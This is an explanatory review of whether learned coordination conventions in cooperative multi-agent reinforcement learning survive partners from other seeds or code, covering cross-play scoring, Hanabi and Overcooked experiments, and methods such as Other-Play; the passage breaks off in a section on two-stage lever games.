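# Do learned coordination strategies survive partners trained with other seeds, settings or code?

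## What is a learned convention, and how is its robustness tested?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, act in a shared environment and improve by trial and error. In the cooperative form, every agent receives the same reward. Over many practice games, the agents get good at playing with one another and pick up conventions. A convention here is a regular pattern in how the agents play together that gives an action a meaning the rules of the game do not give it.

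In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Under the rules, a hint of "blue" tells a partner which of her cards are blue. Agents that have trained together can also come to use it as an instruction to play the leftmost card (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). This second meaning is a learned convention, which nobody writes into the program. Bard, Foerster and colleagues caution in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that "convention" is only a convenient abstraction. A learning agent ends up with a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and observers infer the conventions from how it plays.

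A partner trained separately may interpret the same action differently. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two Hanabi agents from separate training runs. (A training run is one execution of a training program from one random seed, ending in one set of trained agents.) One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other understood the hint as "play your second card". Each had been doing fine with the partner it trained with.

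### The game as a mathematical object

Researchers model games of this kind as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. At each step the game is in some state, which in Hanabi is the full arrangement of deck, hands, played cards and tokens. Each agent receives an observation of part of the state and picks an action. The state and the agents' actions determine a single reward, shared by all agents, and the probability of each possible next state.

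An agent may use everything it has seen and done so far, its history, when it chooses. Its policy assigns a probability to each available action given that history. For two players, write π = (π¹, π²) for the joint policy, with the superscript marking the seat. The quantity to maximise is the expected return

J(π¹, π²) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1 and one point for every card played, J in Hanabi is roughly the average final score.

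Conventions are valuable largely because they let a player convey, through her choice of action, something her partner does not know. But they also arise when no information is hidden. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that meet head-on and must each swerve left or right. Either direction works if both robots follow the same rule, but robots from different training runs would crash half the time.

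### Self-play training

The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which one program controls all the players, lets them play together, and adjusts their policies to raise J(π¹, π²). Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Those are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Bard and colleagues explain that equilibrium strategies in such games are interchangeable, so a player can take her part from any of them and lose nothing. Cooperative games lack that guarantee. How well a Hanabi policy does depends on what the teammate does, and the self-play objective doesn't measure how the policy would do with anybody else.

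### One update of IPPO

Most of the experiments on training settings use independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO). *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) treats IPPO as the standard baseline of its family. "Independent" means that each agent learns from its own observations and treats its partner as part of the environment. The agents often still share one neural network, which speeds up learning.

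Before any play, the engineer chooses the network architecture and the random seed. A feedforward network responds only to the latest observation, whereas a recurrent one (commonly an LSTM or GRU) keeps a running summary of the history. The network has two outputs: the actor gives action probabilities, and the critic gives a value estimate, V, a forecast of the return still to come. The random seed is the number that starts the program's random-number generator. The program uses this generator to set the network's initial weights and, later, to shuffle the deck, sample actions and order its data.

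The program then begins a loop in which it plays a set of games with the current policy, usually many in parallel, and records every observation, action and reward. The batch size determines how much play it gathers before learning from it. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which actions helped, because lucky and unlucky deals average out.

Next the program estimates, for each recorded action, its advantage: how much better things went than the critic expected. The building block is the one-step surprise,

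δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ),

where hₜ is the agent's history at step t. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The λ here is the setting λ_GAE. At 0, the estimate relies on the critic for everything beyond the next step. At 1, the critic's later forecasts cancel out and the estimate rests on the returns the agents observed. Suppose a hint leads the partner to score one point by playing a card two steps later, and γ is 1. The hint gets 0.81 of that point as direct credit if λ_GAE is 0.9, and 0.64 if it is 0.8. At 0, it gets none until the critic has learned that positions after such a hint are worth more. Forkel and colleagues used 0.9 for Hanabi, 0.85 for Yokai and 0.8 for Overcooked.

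The program now shuffles the batch and cuts it into minibatches. For each minibatch it computes a gradient, the direction in which to move the network's weights so as to improve the objective, and takes a step. The learning rate sets the length of that step. The number of minibatches matters too, since cutting the same batch into more pieces means more steps, each on thinner evidence. (Papers sometimes use "batch size" for the minibatch, which is worth checking before comparing their numbers.)

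The objective has three parts. The main one raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of actions with negative advantage, within limits. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the program maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, a common value, an action that had probability 0.30 and turned out well brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.36. The clipping keeps a single batch from dragging the policy too far. A penalty term trains the critic to forecast better.

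The third part is the entropy bonus, α · Ent(π). Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the actions, measures how spread out the action probabilities are. An even choice between two actions has entropy 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice about 0.06. The entropy coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. At α = 0.01, the bonus for an even choice is about 0.006 larger than for the 99-to-1 choice, and at α = 0.05 about 0.03 larger, on a scale where a played card scores 1. These differences are small, but they apply at every decision and matter most where two actions seem almost equally good.

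After a few passes over the batch, the program throws the data away and plays new games with the updated policy. Each new batch therefore depends on what the policy learned from earlier ones, so an initial difference between two runs can affect all later training.

Hyperparameters are training settings that the engineer chooses, such as learning rate, batch size, α, λ_GAE and architecture. Implementation details are code-level choices that a description of the method leaves open, such as how to draw initial weights or whether to cap the size of a gradient. The distinction between the two is loose. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) count λ_GAE, the learning-rate schedule and the number of minibatches as implementation details, along with items that few papers would report.

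### Scoring a pair of runs

To see whether conventions carry over, researchers train several runs, then swap partners. Take run 1 and run 2, with joint policies π₁ = (π₁¹, π₁²) and π₂ = (π₂¹, π₂²). The subscript gives the run and the superscript the seat. The cross-play score is

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ].

The formula includes both seatings because the seats can differ. In Hanabi, for example, one player moves first. With more than two players, Forkel and colleagues average over all the ways of assigning the runs to the seats. A run's self-play score, SP, uses the same formula with one run in both places, which reduces to J(π₁¹, π₁²). In practice, J is an average over games played. Forkel and colleagues used 5,000 games for a self-play score, and Hu and colleagues used 10,000 for each pair.

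Here is an invented example with three Hanabi runs. The row gives the run in seat 1, the column the run in seat 2.

| | Run A in seat 2 | Run B in seat 2 | Run C in seat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A in seat 1 | 24 | 6 | 20 |
| Run B in seat 1 | 4 | 23 | 8 |
| Run C in seat 1 | 22 | 12 | 22 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average (24 + 23 + 22) / 3 = 23. Off the diagonal, XP(A, B) is ½(6 + 4) = 5, XP(A, C) is ½(20 + 22) = 21 and XP(B, C) is ½(8 + 12) = 10, for an average of 12. Average XP is 11 points below average SP, so a team from this training program loses almost half its score on average when one member comes from a different run.

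Run B pulls that average down. Runs A and C score nearly as well with each other as with their own partners, but B scores poorly with both. Without B, average SP is still 23, average XP rises to 21 and the gap shrinks to 2. Hu and colleagues report their cross-play results both with and without the worst agent. Outliers matter because each run takes so much computing time that studies usually have only a few. Forkel and colleagues report more than 40 hours on one graphics processor for a single two-player Hanabi run. The pairs are also not independent samples, since every run appears in several of them, which is a problem for the error bars both here and in cross-implementation tests.

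A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also mislead, because the gap is informative only when self-play scores are high. Two runs that never learned to play may score 2 in self-play and 2 when paired with each other, and this gap of zero gives no information about their conventions.

Inter-seed cross-play, by far the most common test, is cross-play between runs that differ only in their seeds. Cross-implementation cross-play is between runs that follow the same method but differ in implementation details.

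### What the parties may agree on in advance

These scores are used to study a larger problem, which Hu and colleagues named zero-shot coordination. Several designers who have had no contact with each other will build agents that must work together in games nobody has specified yet. The problem is to find a learning method that all the designers should adopt. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic. "Zero-shot" means that the agents play together without any practice beforehand. Hanabi researchers also study ad hoc teamwork, a looser problem in which an agent must fit in with teammates of any kind. For that problem, Bard and colleagues propose letting the agent watch its new teammates play ten games before it joins them.

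In the original version of zero-shot coordination, the parties share a method but no labels. One engineer's program may number red as colour 1 and blue as colour 2, while another's does the reverse, so an agreement to "favour colour 1" would be useless. Each party trains a full team and keeps one agent from it, and these agents then play together.

Treutlein and colleagues argue for a stricter rule, under which the parties may agree on high-level ideas for a learning method but not on seeds, parameters or code. If two firms shared all of these, and their hardware performed the calculations identically, both runs would produce the same network. Cross-play would then equal self-play whatever the method, so even the worst convention-forming algorithm would appear fully robust. Sending the other firm a copy of the trained agents would have the same effect. In either case the firms have picked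 a convention together in advance, which people meeting a new partner cannot do, and their agents would be no better at coordinating with those of a third firm that missed the agreement.

Treutlein and colleagues built a subtler form of the same trick, in which each party trains several candidate policies and keeps the one that an agreed scoring function ranks highest. The function was a neural network with random weights, drawn from a fixed seed. They proved the approach optimal under their formal version of the no-labels rule, but concluded that the rule was wrong because the ranking is as arbitrary as any private convention. They concede a weakness in their replacement, which is that nobody has drawn a sharp line between a high-level idea and an implementation detail. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) criticises the assumption that all parties know exactly which game they are playing,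 and know that the others know it.

Inter-seed cross-play falls well short of the stricter rule, because its runs share everything except the seed. The full test would have independent teams write the method from scratch, which Wolski and colleagues say would take too many resources to be practical. Hu and colleagues defended testing across seeds alone, arguing that if agents trained by the same method with different seeds cannot cooperate, they are unlikely to cooperate with anything else. That seems right, and failure between seeds is strong evidence of fragile conventions. But success between seeds does not show whether the conventions would survive a change of settings or code.

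### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Three games supply most of the evidence.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and a discard recovers one. Three wrong plays end the game, and the published rules then give a score of 0, though many researchers let the team keep its points. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards the team needs. Players therefore have to convey more with each hint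 than it literally states, which encourages private conventions.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted Overcooked from a video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it for a reward of 20. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still or interact with whatever it faces. The hard part is dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way. Overcooked has no fixed maximum score like Hanabi's 25, so point gaps can't be compared directly between the two games. Ten points is 40 per cent of a perfect Hanabi score but half the reward for one soup in Overcooked.

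A more serious complaint about Overcooked, made in *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), is that most of its cross-play failures come from poor state coverage, meaning that a new partner leads the agent into situations it rarely or never met in training. The agent may then fail even if its conventions don't clash with its partner's. The paper judges the original game unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination and introduces a version that adds chance events and information that only one cook has.

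Yokai is the newest of the three test beds. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling (2025), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, adapted it from a cooperative card game in which players take turns peeking at face-down cards and moving them to group them by colour. A player has to remember what she saw, keep track of cards that have since moved, and work out what her partner knows. In the journal version, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) explain that they introduced a new benchmark because inter-seed cross-play in Hanabi had come so close to perfect that the game could no longer separate good methods from better ones.

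## Why do agents that differ only in random seed often fail together?

Many cooperative games have several strategies that work equally well as long as all team members use the same one. Self-play gives a team no reason to prefer one over another. Small random differences early in a run determine which one the team starts to use, and further training reinforces that choice, a process researchers call symmetry breaking. Two runs that differ only in seed can therefore produce strategies that score the same but are incompatible.

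### Breaking a tie

The two robots that meet head-on show how it works. Say that robot 1 swerves left with probability p and robot 2 with probability q, and that the pair earns 1 if both follow the same rule and 0 if they crash. The expected return is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If robot 1 raises p slightly, J changes at the rate 2q − 1. When q is exactly ½, that rate is zero, because left and right both work half the time. But random initial weights almost never produce an exact tie. Suppose p starts at 0.50 and q at 0.51. The rate for robot 1 is then 0.02, so training nudges p upwards. Once p is above ½, training nudges q upwards too, which strengthens the push on p. The process stops only when both robots always swerve left. If q had started at 0.49, both would have ended up always swerving right. Luck in the sampled games has a similar effect, since a few extra left-left meetings in the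 first batch also push p and q upwards.

Hu and colleagues give a general definition of such ties. A symmetry, φ, is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. For the transition probabilities, for example, this means

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The same must hold for rewards and observations. Any policy π then has a relabelled twin, φ(π), which does the relabelled action in the relabelled situation. If both partners switch to their twins, nothing changes:

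J(π¹, π²) = J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)).

Hanabi's rules treat the five colours alike, so there are 120 ways to relabel them, and a convention that depends on particular colours can have up to 120 equally good versions. One self-play run may find a pair of policies π = (π¹, π²) and another may find a relabelled version φ(π), because both get the same score under the training objective. If only one partner uses the relabelled version, the return J(π¹, φ(π²)) can be far lower than when both use the same one.

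Hu and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a lever game. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. A team trained in self-play settles on one lever and earns 1 point every time. Players from two different teams match with probability 1/10, so their expected score is 0.1.

If one lever pays only 0.9 while the other nine still pay 1, strangers who choose among those nine match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one they can single out without labels, so they can both choose it and earn 0.9. This is their best choice, and Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds it.

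Self-play settles on a lever that pays 1 because its objective counts only what the team earns with itself. Training favours these levers from the early steps, since the push towards a lever is its payoff times the partner's current probability of choosing it. If both players start by choosing evenly, the push is 0.10 for each lever that pays 1 and 0.09 for the odd one, which pays 0.9. Hu and colleagues write that self-play would never choose the odd lever. This is strictly true only of a learner that finds the best joint policy. A learner that follows the gradient could get stuck on the odd lever if its starting weights happened to favour it by more than about 11 per cent. In their experiment, though, the self-play agents earned the full 1.0 in training and then failed with independently trained partners.

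More training doesn't undo an early choice. Bard and colleagues explain why for Hanabi, where the value of a hint depends on how the partner will read it, which depends on the other situations in which the team uses the same hint. If an agent tries a new use for a hint while its partner still reads it the old way, the result is bad, so the agent learns to avoid the new use, even if the team would score more once both had switched. In the extreme case, players ignore all hints and give no useful ones. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the team can stay that way indefinitely.

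### Early evidence from Hanabi

In 2019, Bard and colleagues trained 50 independent two-player Hanabi teams with an actor-critic method and the same hyperparameters. About a third got stuck below 15 points, a failure to learn the game well that has little to do with coordination between runs. But teams with similar final scores had learned very different conventions. One team used colour hints to signal that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to signal which card to play. Rank hints also pointed to different card positions in different teams.

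Bard and colleagues then took the ten best of these agents, added one trained with another method, and had every pair play 1,000 games. All the agents scored 20 or more with their own partners. Their scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored close to zero with all of them. The scoring makes the fall look steeper, because Bard and colleagues kept the published rule that a game scores 0 points after three wrong plays. They note that this rule matters much more between agents that had not trained together than in self-play.

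The added agent came from Rainbow, a method that learns to predict the return of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Its runs, by contrast, all learned nearly the same strategy, which was to hint mainly by rank, usually to mark the partner's newest card as playable. Bard and colleagues guess at two causes. Their Rainbow agent remembered only the last action, which leaves far fewer possible strategies. It also played so randomly at first that every game ended in failure, so all runs may have started their real learning from about the same near-zero predictions. The best Rainbow agent scored lower than the best actor-critic agent, at 20.64 points against 22.73. The evidence that the runs agreed is indirect, since it comes from learning curves and hinting habits, and only one Rainbow agent took part in the pairing test.

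In full Hanabi, two runs could diverge for many reasons. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a much smaller game, Tiny Hanabi, with three players. The dealer picks hand A or hand B with equal probability, and only player 1 sees which. Player 1 sends one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 each answer a or b, and everyone earns 1 if both answers match the hand and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either hand, and the rules don't favour one code over the other.

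MacQueen and Wright solved the game with counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm best known from poker programs. It keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and shifts probability towards the actions with the largest totals. They ran it 30 times in self-play, for 10,000 iterations each, and changed only the random starting values. Some runs settled on one code and some on the other, and players from runs with opposite codes failed together. In the worst case, changing partners lost the team about 1, the whole payoff. Mismatched codes can therefore be worse than no code, since a team with opposite codes earns 0 in every game but would earn 0.5 on average if players 2 and 3 ignored the signal and always answered a.

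MacQueen and Wright also ran a variant of the algorithm on three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards, and got a very different result. Across 900 runs, in 30 batches of 30, the strategies did vary. MacQueen and Wright compared the probability each strategy gave to every possible course of the game, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The most dissimilar pair in a batch scored between 0.21 and 0.26. But the strategies lost very little when they played against opponents from another run. The calculated upper limit on the loss works out at about 0.026 on average, and the actual losses were smaller. So separate runs can produce noticeably different strategies that are still compatible.

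### What a convention consists of

Low cross-play scores show that partners misunderstand each other, but not which actions they misread. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured which actions partners misread in Hanabi by comparing how often played cards fail with how often they would fail if hints meant only what they literally state.

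Whenever a player plays a card, the program lists every hand she could be holding, given what her hints reveal and rule out. It excludes the cards she can see in her partner's hand, in the discard pile and on the stacks. It weights each possible hand by the number of ways to draw it from the remaining cards. This gives the exact probability that the card she plays won't fit on any stack. Suppose a partner opens the game by hinting that one card is blue, and no other blue cards are in view. Three of the ten blue cards are 1s, the only rank that fits on an empty stack, so playing the card should fail 70 per cent of the time.

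The convention gap is the average of these probabilities over many plays, minus the actual failure rate. In an example from the paper, five plays have failure probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and one play fails. The expected failure rate is 0.4 and the actual rate is 0.2, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

Fukushima and Puphal applied the measure to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that produces a series of levels. Level 1 learns to take past actions literally, and each later level learns to interpret the play of the level below. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. It was 26.2 for human players in 425 games from an online Hanabi site, and 27.6 in a second collection of 1,858 games from the same site. These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players might well have a smaller gap.

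Most of the level-5 gap comes from one simple rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. When level-5 agents play a card that has just received a colour hint, the literal risk of failure averages 41.1 per cent, but only 0.8 per cent of these plays fail. These plays make up 40 per cent of the total and account for 75 per cent of the gap. The human players follow the same rule with nearly the same success. They also use a hint on one card to tell their partner to play a different one, which the agents almost never do. In 193 human plays of this kind, on cards that no hint had touched, the literal risk was 69.6 per cent and the actual failure rate was 5.7 per cent.

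The colour rule leads to more failed plays when a partner doesn't share it. Level-1 agents give colour hints without meaning "play this card", but a level-5 agent paired with one still played cards straight after colour hints. Of these plays, 13.3 per cent failed, compared with about 1 per cent among level-5 agents. The mixed pair averaged 19.3 points, below the 21.1 that level-1 agents score among themselves.

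The rule is also hard to remove. Fukushima and Puphal barred level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint on it. The average score fell by 2.0 points, but the agents still played many of the same cards successfully a turn later. When the agents could never play a card on colour hints alone, the score fell by 5.8 points. The hint's meaning therefore doesn't depend on one particular response, which may help explain why single exploratory moves rarely change a convention.

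A positive gap does not prove that a convention exists. Fukushima and Puphal point out that a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards will also produce such a gap. But the failures with level-1 partners fit their interpretation well.

They also compared five seeds at each of levels 2 to 5. Agents trained with different seeds shared the common conventions and differed mostly in rare ones. For one rare type of play at level 3, the gap ranged from 14 to 45 points depending on the seed. Ordinary self-play probably doesn't produce agents this similar, because off-belief learning starts every run from the same literal reading of hints. The actor-critic runs of 2019 had no such common starting point, and their agents used the most basic hints to mean different things.

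### Failures without a clash of conventions

Some failures between seeds are unrelated to what an action means. One agent may have learned to play badly, or its training may have had poor state coverage, which Gessler and colleagues blame for most cross-play failures in Overcooked.

Gessler and colleagues' Button Game isolates the problem of state coverage. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb, so he could always guess correctly without any agreement with Alice. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs in self-play, the players failed with partners from other pairs. Each Alice had learned to favour particular buttons, so her Bob had little practice with the other bulbs. A Bob who trained with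 an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

The Button Game would look like a clash of conventions in a table of cross-play scores. Overcooked has the same ambiguity. Gessler and colleagues tested agents from earlier research in its simplest kitchen and found that the agents stopped making progress if a human left plates on several counters. The agents still had everything they needed to make soup, but they stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

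To find out how much of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations, they trained ten runs in ordinary self-play and ten with extra starting positions. To create the extra positions, they had policies from different runs play together and saved every tenth state. Each run then continued in self-play, with games starting from the saved states. They repeated this procedure ten times during training and kept the total amount of training the same. Agents from different runs never learned together, but they practised in situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. The table gives the average scores.

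| Kitchen layout | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, extra starting positions | Cross-play, extra starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

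Ordinary self-play agents already cooperated across seeds in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. In Forced Coordination, the extra positions almost closed the gap. In the other two layouts, they more than doubled the cross-play score, and no pairing still failed completely.

These numbers support the diagnosis of poor state coverage, but not the stronger claim by Gessler and colleagues that the extra positions nearly close the gap in every layout. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, cross-play scores remain about a quarter below self-play scores. The remaining gap could come from real conventions, such as which way round to walk, or from situations that the saved states still missed. All ten runs also drew their starting positions from the same collection, which may have led them to similar habits. If so, part of the improvement came from more compatible conventions rather than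 better coverage.

Gessler and colleagues report that covering more states in training was not enough to make agents coordinate well in the OvercookedV2 layouts with hidden information.

### When does a task need conventions?

A task needs conventions when it has several good joint strategies, but partners do badly if each follows a different one. Tiny Hanabi has two such strategies, one for each code. In Leduc poker, by contrast, players could combine strategies from different runs with almost no loss in performance.

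Hidden information often creates this situation, but only if a player needs the information and can get it only by interpreting a partner's choices. In the Button Game, Bob can read the answer off the bulb, but in Hanabi the hints are too few for their literal content to be enough. Gessler and colleagues add that hidden information matters only if the game has enough chance events. Without them, a team can memorise one fixed sequence of moves and ignore its observations. If everyone can see the full state, each player can work out all the best joint plans on the spot. The team then fails only if the players pick plans that clash immediately, as the two robots do.

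Even then, something outside the team may settle the choice. Driving has many ties to break, such as which side of the road to use and who gives way at a merge, but *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between self-play and cross-play. The researchers used IPPO to adapt driving agents to simulated versions of new cities, trained five seeds for each transfer, and tested all 25 pairings. In the most successful version of the Boston-to-Singapore transfer, vehicles reached their goals 94.3 per cent of the time, whether their partners came from the same run or a different one. For transfers from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh, the two success rates never differed by more than half a percentage point.

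These runs had much more in common than the Hanabi runs did. Each began from the same policy, which Wang and colleagues had trained to imitate human drivers in the original city. During self-play, a penalty discouraged the agents from moving far from that policy. Wang and colleagues credit the shared starting policy and the penalty for the agreement between seeds. The city map also fixed the direction of traffic, so human driving and road rules had already settled many of the choices that the random seed might otherwise have decided. The task probably helps too, because each vehicle can see its neighbours' positions and speeds and is rewarded for reaching its own goal without crashing or leaving the road.

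The agents performed worse when the surrounding vehicles followed recorded human journeys. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of conventions the agents had shared, such as merging on the assumption that the other car will make room. That may be right, but the recorded cars could not react to anything, so even an agent that drove exactly like a human would sometimes have struggled.

Agents that had never learned from human drivers would provide a better test of whether driving needs conventions. Wang and colleagues trained five such runs from scratch, and in self-play they reached their goals about 99 per cent of the time, though they drove less like people. But the cross-play test covered only agents that started from human driving, so it doesn't show whether agents trained with different seeds would have coordinated without that start.

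## Which training methods aim to make independent runs agree?

Self-play chooses between equally good strategies by chance, and researchers have designed several training methods to prevent this. The main ones are Other-Play, which pairs an agent with relabelled versions of its partner, and off-belief learning, in which agents interpret past actions as if a fixed policy had taken them. Both methods reach the same answer in a small guessing game, but in different ways.

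### The cat/dog game

In one game, Alice can see a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and can't see it. Alice can signal "on" or "off" with a light bulb at no penalty. She can remove the wall so that Bob sees the pet, but the team then loses 3 points. Or she can bail out, which ends the game with 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess "cat" or "dog", and the team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. He can also bail out for 1 point. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game with slightly different payoffs, and the ones given here come from Forkel and colleagues.

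The team earns 10 points if Alice and Bob share a convention, whether "on" means cat and "off" means dog or the reverse. If they have learned opposite conventions, every guess is wrong and they lose 10. If self-play runs split evenly between the two conventions, the average cross-play score is 0. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which gives language models the same puzzle, notes that independent players cannot settle on one convention within a single round. Removing the wall earns 10 − 3 = 7 points with any partner who guesses what he sees.

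### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues kept self-play but changed its objective in 2020. Instead of J(π¹, π²), Other-Play maximises

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a symmetry, drawn with equal probability from all the symmetries of the game. The partner φ(π²) follows the same strategy as π² but may have swapped the labels.

One symmetry of the cat/dog game swaps the two signalling conventions. A team that signals therefore earns 10 with half of the relabelled partners and −10 with the other half, so its Other-Play value is 0. A team that removes the wall earns 7 with all of them, so removing the wall has the higher Other-Play value.

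The same arithmetic explains why Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever in the ten-lever game. A lever with a reward of 1 has an Other-Play value of only about 0.11, because the relabelled partner may pull any of the nine such levers. No other lever has a reward of 0.9, so every relabelled partner still pulls that one and its value is 0.9. In an experiment with 30 seeds, Other-Play agents chose this lever both in training and with partners from other runs.

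At the start of each training game, the program draws a separate random relabelling for each agent instead of calculating the average over all symmetries. Each agent sees and acts under its own relabelling until the game ends. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues relabelled the colours, so blue cards might appear as colour 1 to Alice and as colour 4 to Bob. Suppose Alice starts hinting colour 1 to mean "play your newest card". Bob sees that hint as colour 1 in only a fifth of the games, so he can't learn a special meaning for it. But he can still learn that a hint of any colour means "play your newest card", because that rule works under every relabelling. Nothing else about training has to change, so an engineer can add Other-Play to any self-play method.

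Relabelling both agents gives the same average as relabelling only one. If both partners switch labels in the same way, their score stays the same, so only the difference between their relabellings matters. Two independent draws from the set of symmetries produce every possible difference equally often. Hence

J_OP(π) = average over φ₁ and φ₂ of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)).

The right-hand side is the expected score of two strangers who follow the same strategy but each choose their labels at random.

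Hu and colleagues use this result to argue that Other-Play is the best method two designers could agree on. Each designer picks a learning rule, a procedure that turns the description of a game into a policy. The two rules form a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can raise the expected score by changing only their own rule. Without labels to distinguish a policy from its relabelled versions, a learning rule must produce all of them equally often. The designers' expected score is then the right-hand side of the formula for some strategy π, and Other-Play picks the π that maximises it. Hu and colleagues conclude that Other-Play on both sides is the meta-equilibrium with the highest expected score, though their proof assumes that only one π achieves this maximum.

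Other-Play stops agents from choosing between relabelled copies of a strategy, but they can still adopt any convention that relabelling leaves unchanged. The engineer still decides which symmetries to list, which underlying learning algorithm to use and which network to train.

### The Hanabi experiment

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game. They also trained SAD, with and without Other-Play, on an auxiliary task of predicting whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. They used four network architectures, with one or two ordinary layers before the LSTM layers and with or without a connection that bypasses the LSTM. They trained three seeds of each architecture, giving 12 agents per method, and tested every pairing.

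| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely changed the self-play score. But the auxiliary task alone raised the cross-play score by 15 points, even though it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on what the hints literally reveal and on confident predictions. Another engineer could easily leave out such a training aid and still claim to use the same method.

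This was a harder test than ordinary inter-seed cross-play because the partners had different architectures in 54 of the 66 pairs formed by the twelve agents. With Other-Play and no auxiliary task, agents with the simplest architecture cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Larger networks learned more varied strategies, and their cross-play scores fell. Architecture seems to have mattered less with the auxiliary task. In the off-belief learning paper, Hu and colleagues trained five seeds of Other-Play on a single architecture, also with the auxiliary task, and cross-play averaged 21.77, about the same as the 22.07 for mixed architectures. The comparison is rough because the network and training setup had changed between the two papers.

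Some arbitrary conventions survived Other-Play. The worst partner in the group trained with Other-Play alone used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours does not discourage this rule, because it treats all colours alike. Nor would it discourage a rule that every colour hint means "play your first card", and an agent that had learned one rule would fail with an agent that had learned the other.

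### When Other-Play has several best answers

Treutlein and colleagues showed that the assumption of a single best strategy can be false. In their two-stage lever game, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 point each time they choose the same lever and lose 1 point each time they don't. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled in the first.

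Neither lever stands out, so in the first round the players can only guess, and they match half the time. After a match, they can both pull the same lever again or both switch, and either rule guarantees a second match. After a mismatch, they have to guess again, because Treutlein and colleagues also treat the two players as interchangeable, so neither can be the one who always switches. With either rule, the expected score is 0 for the first round and ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 for the second.

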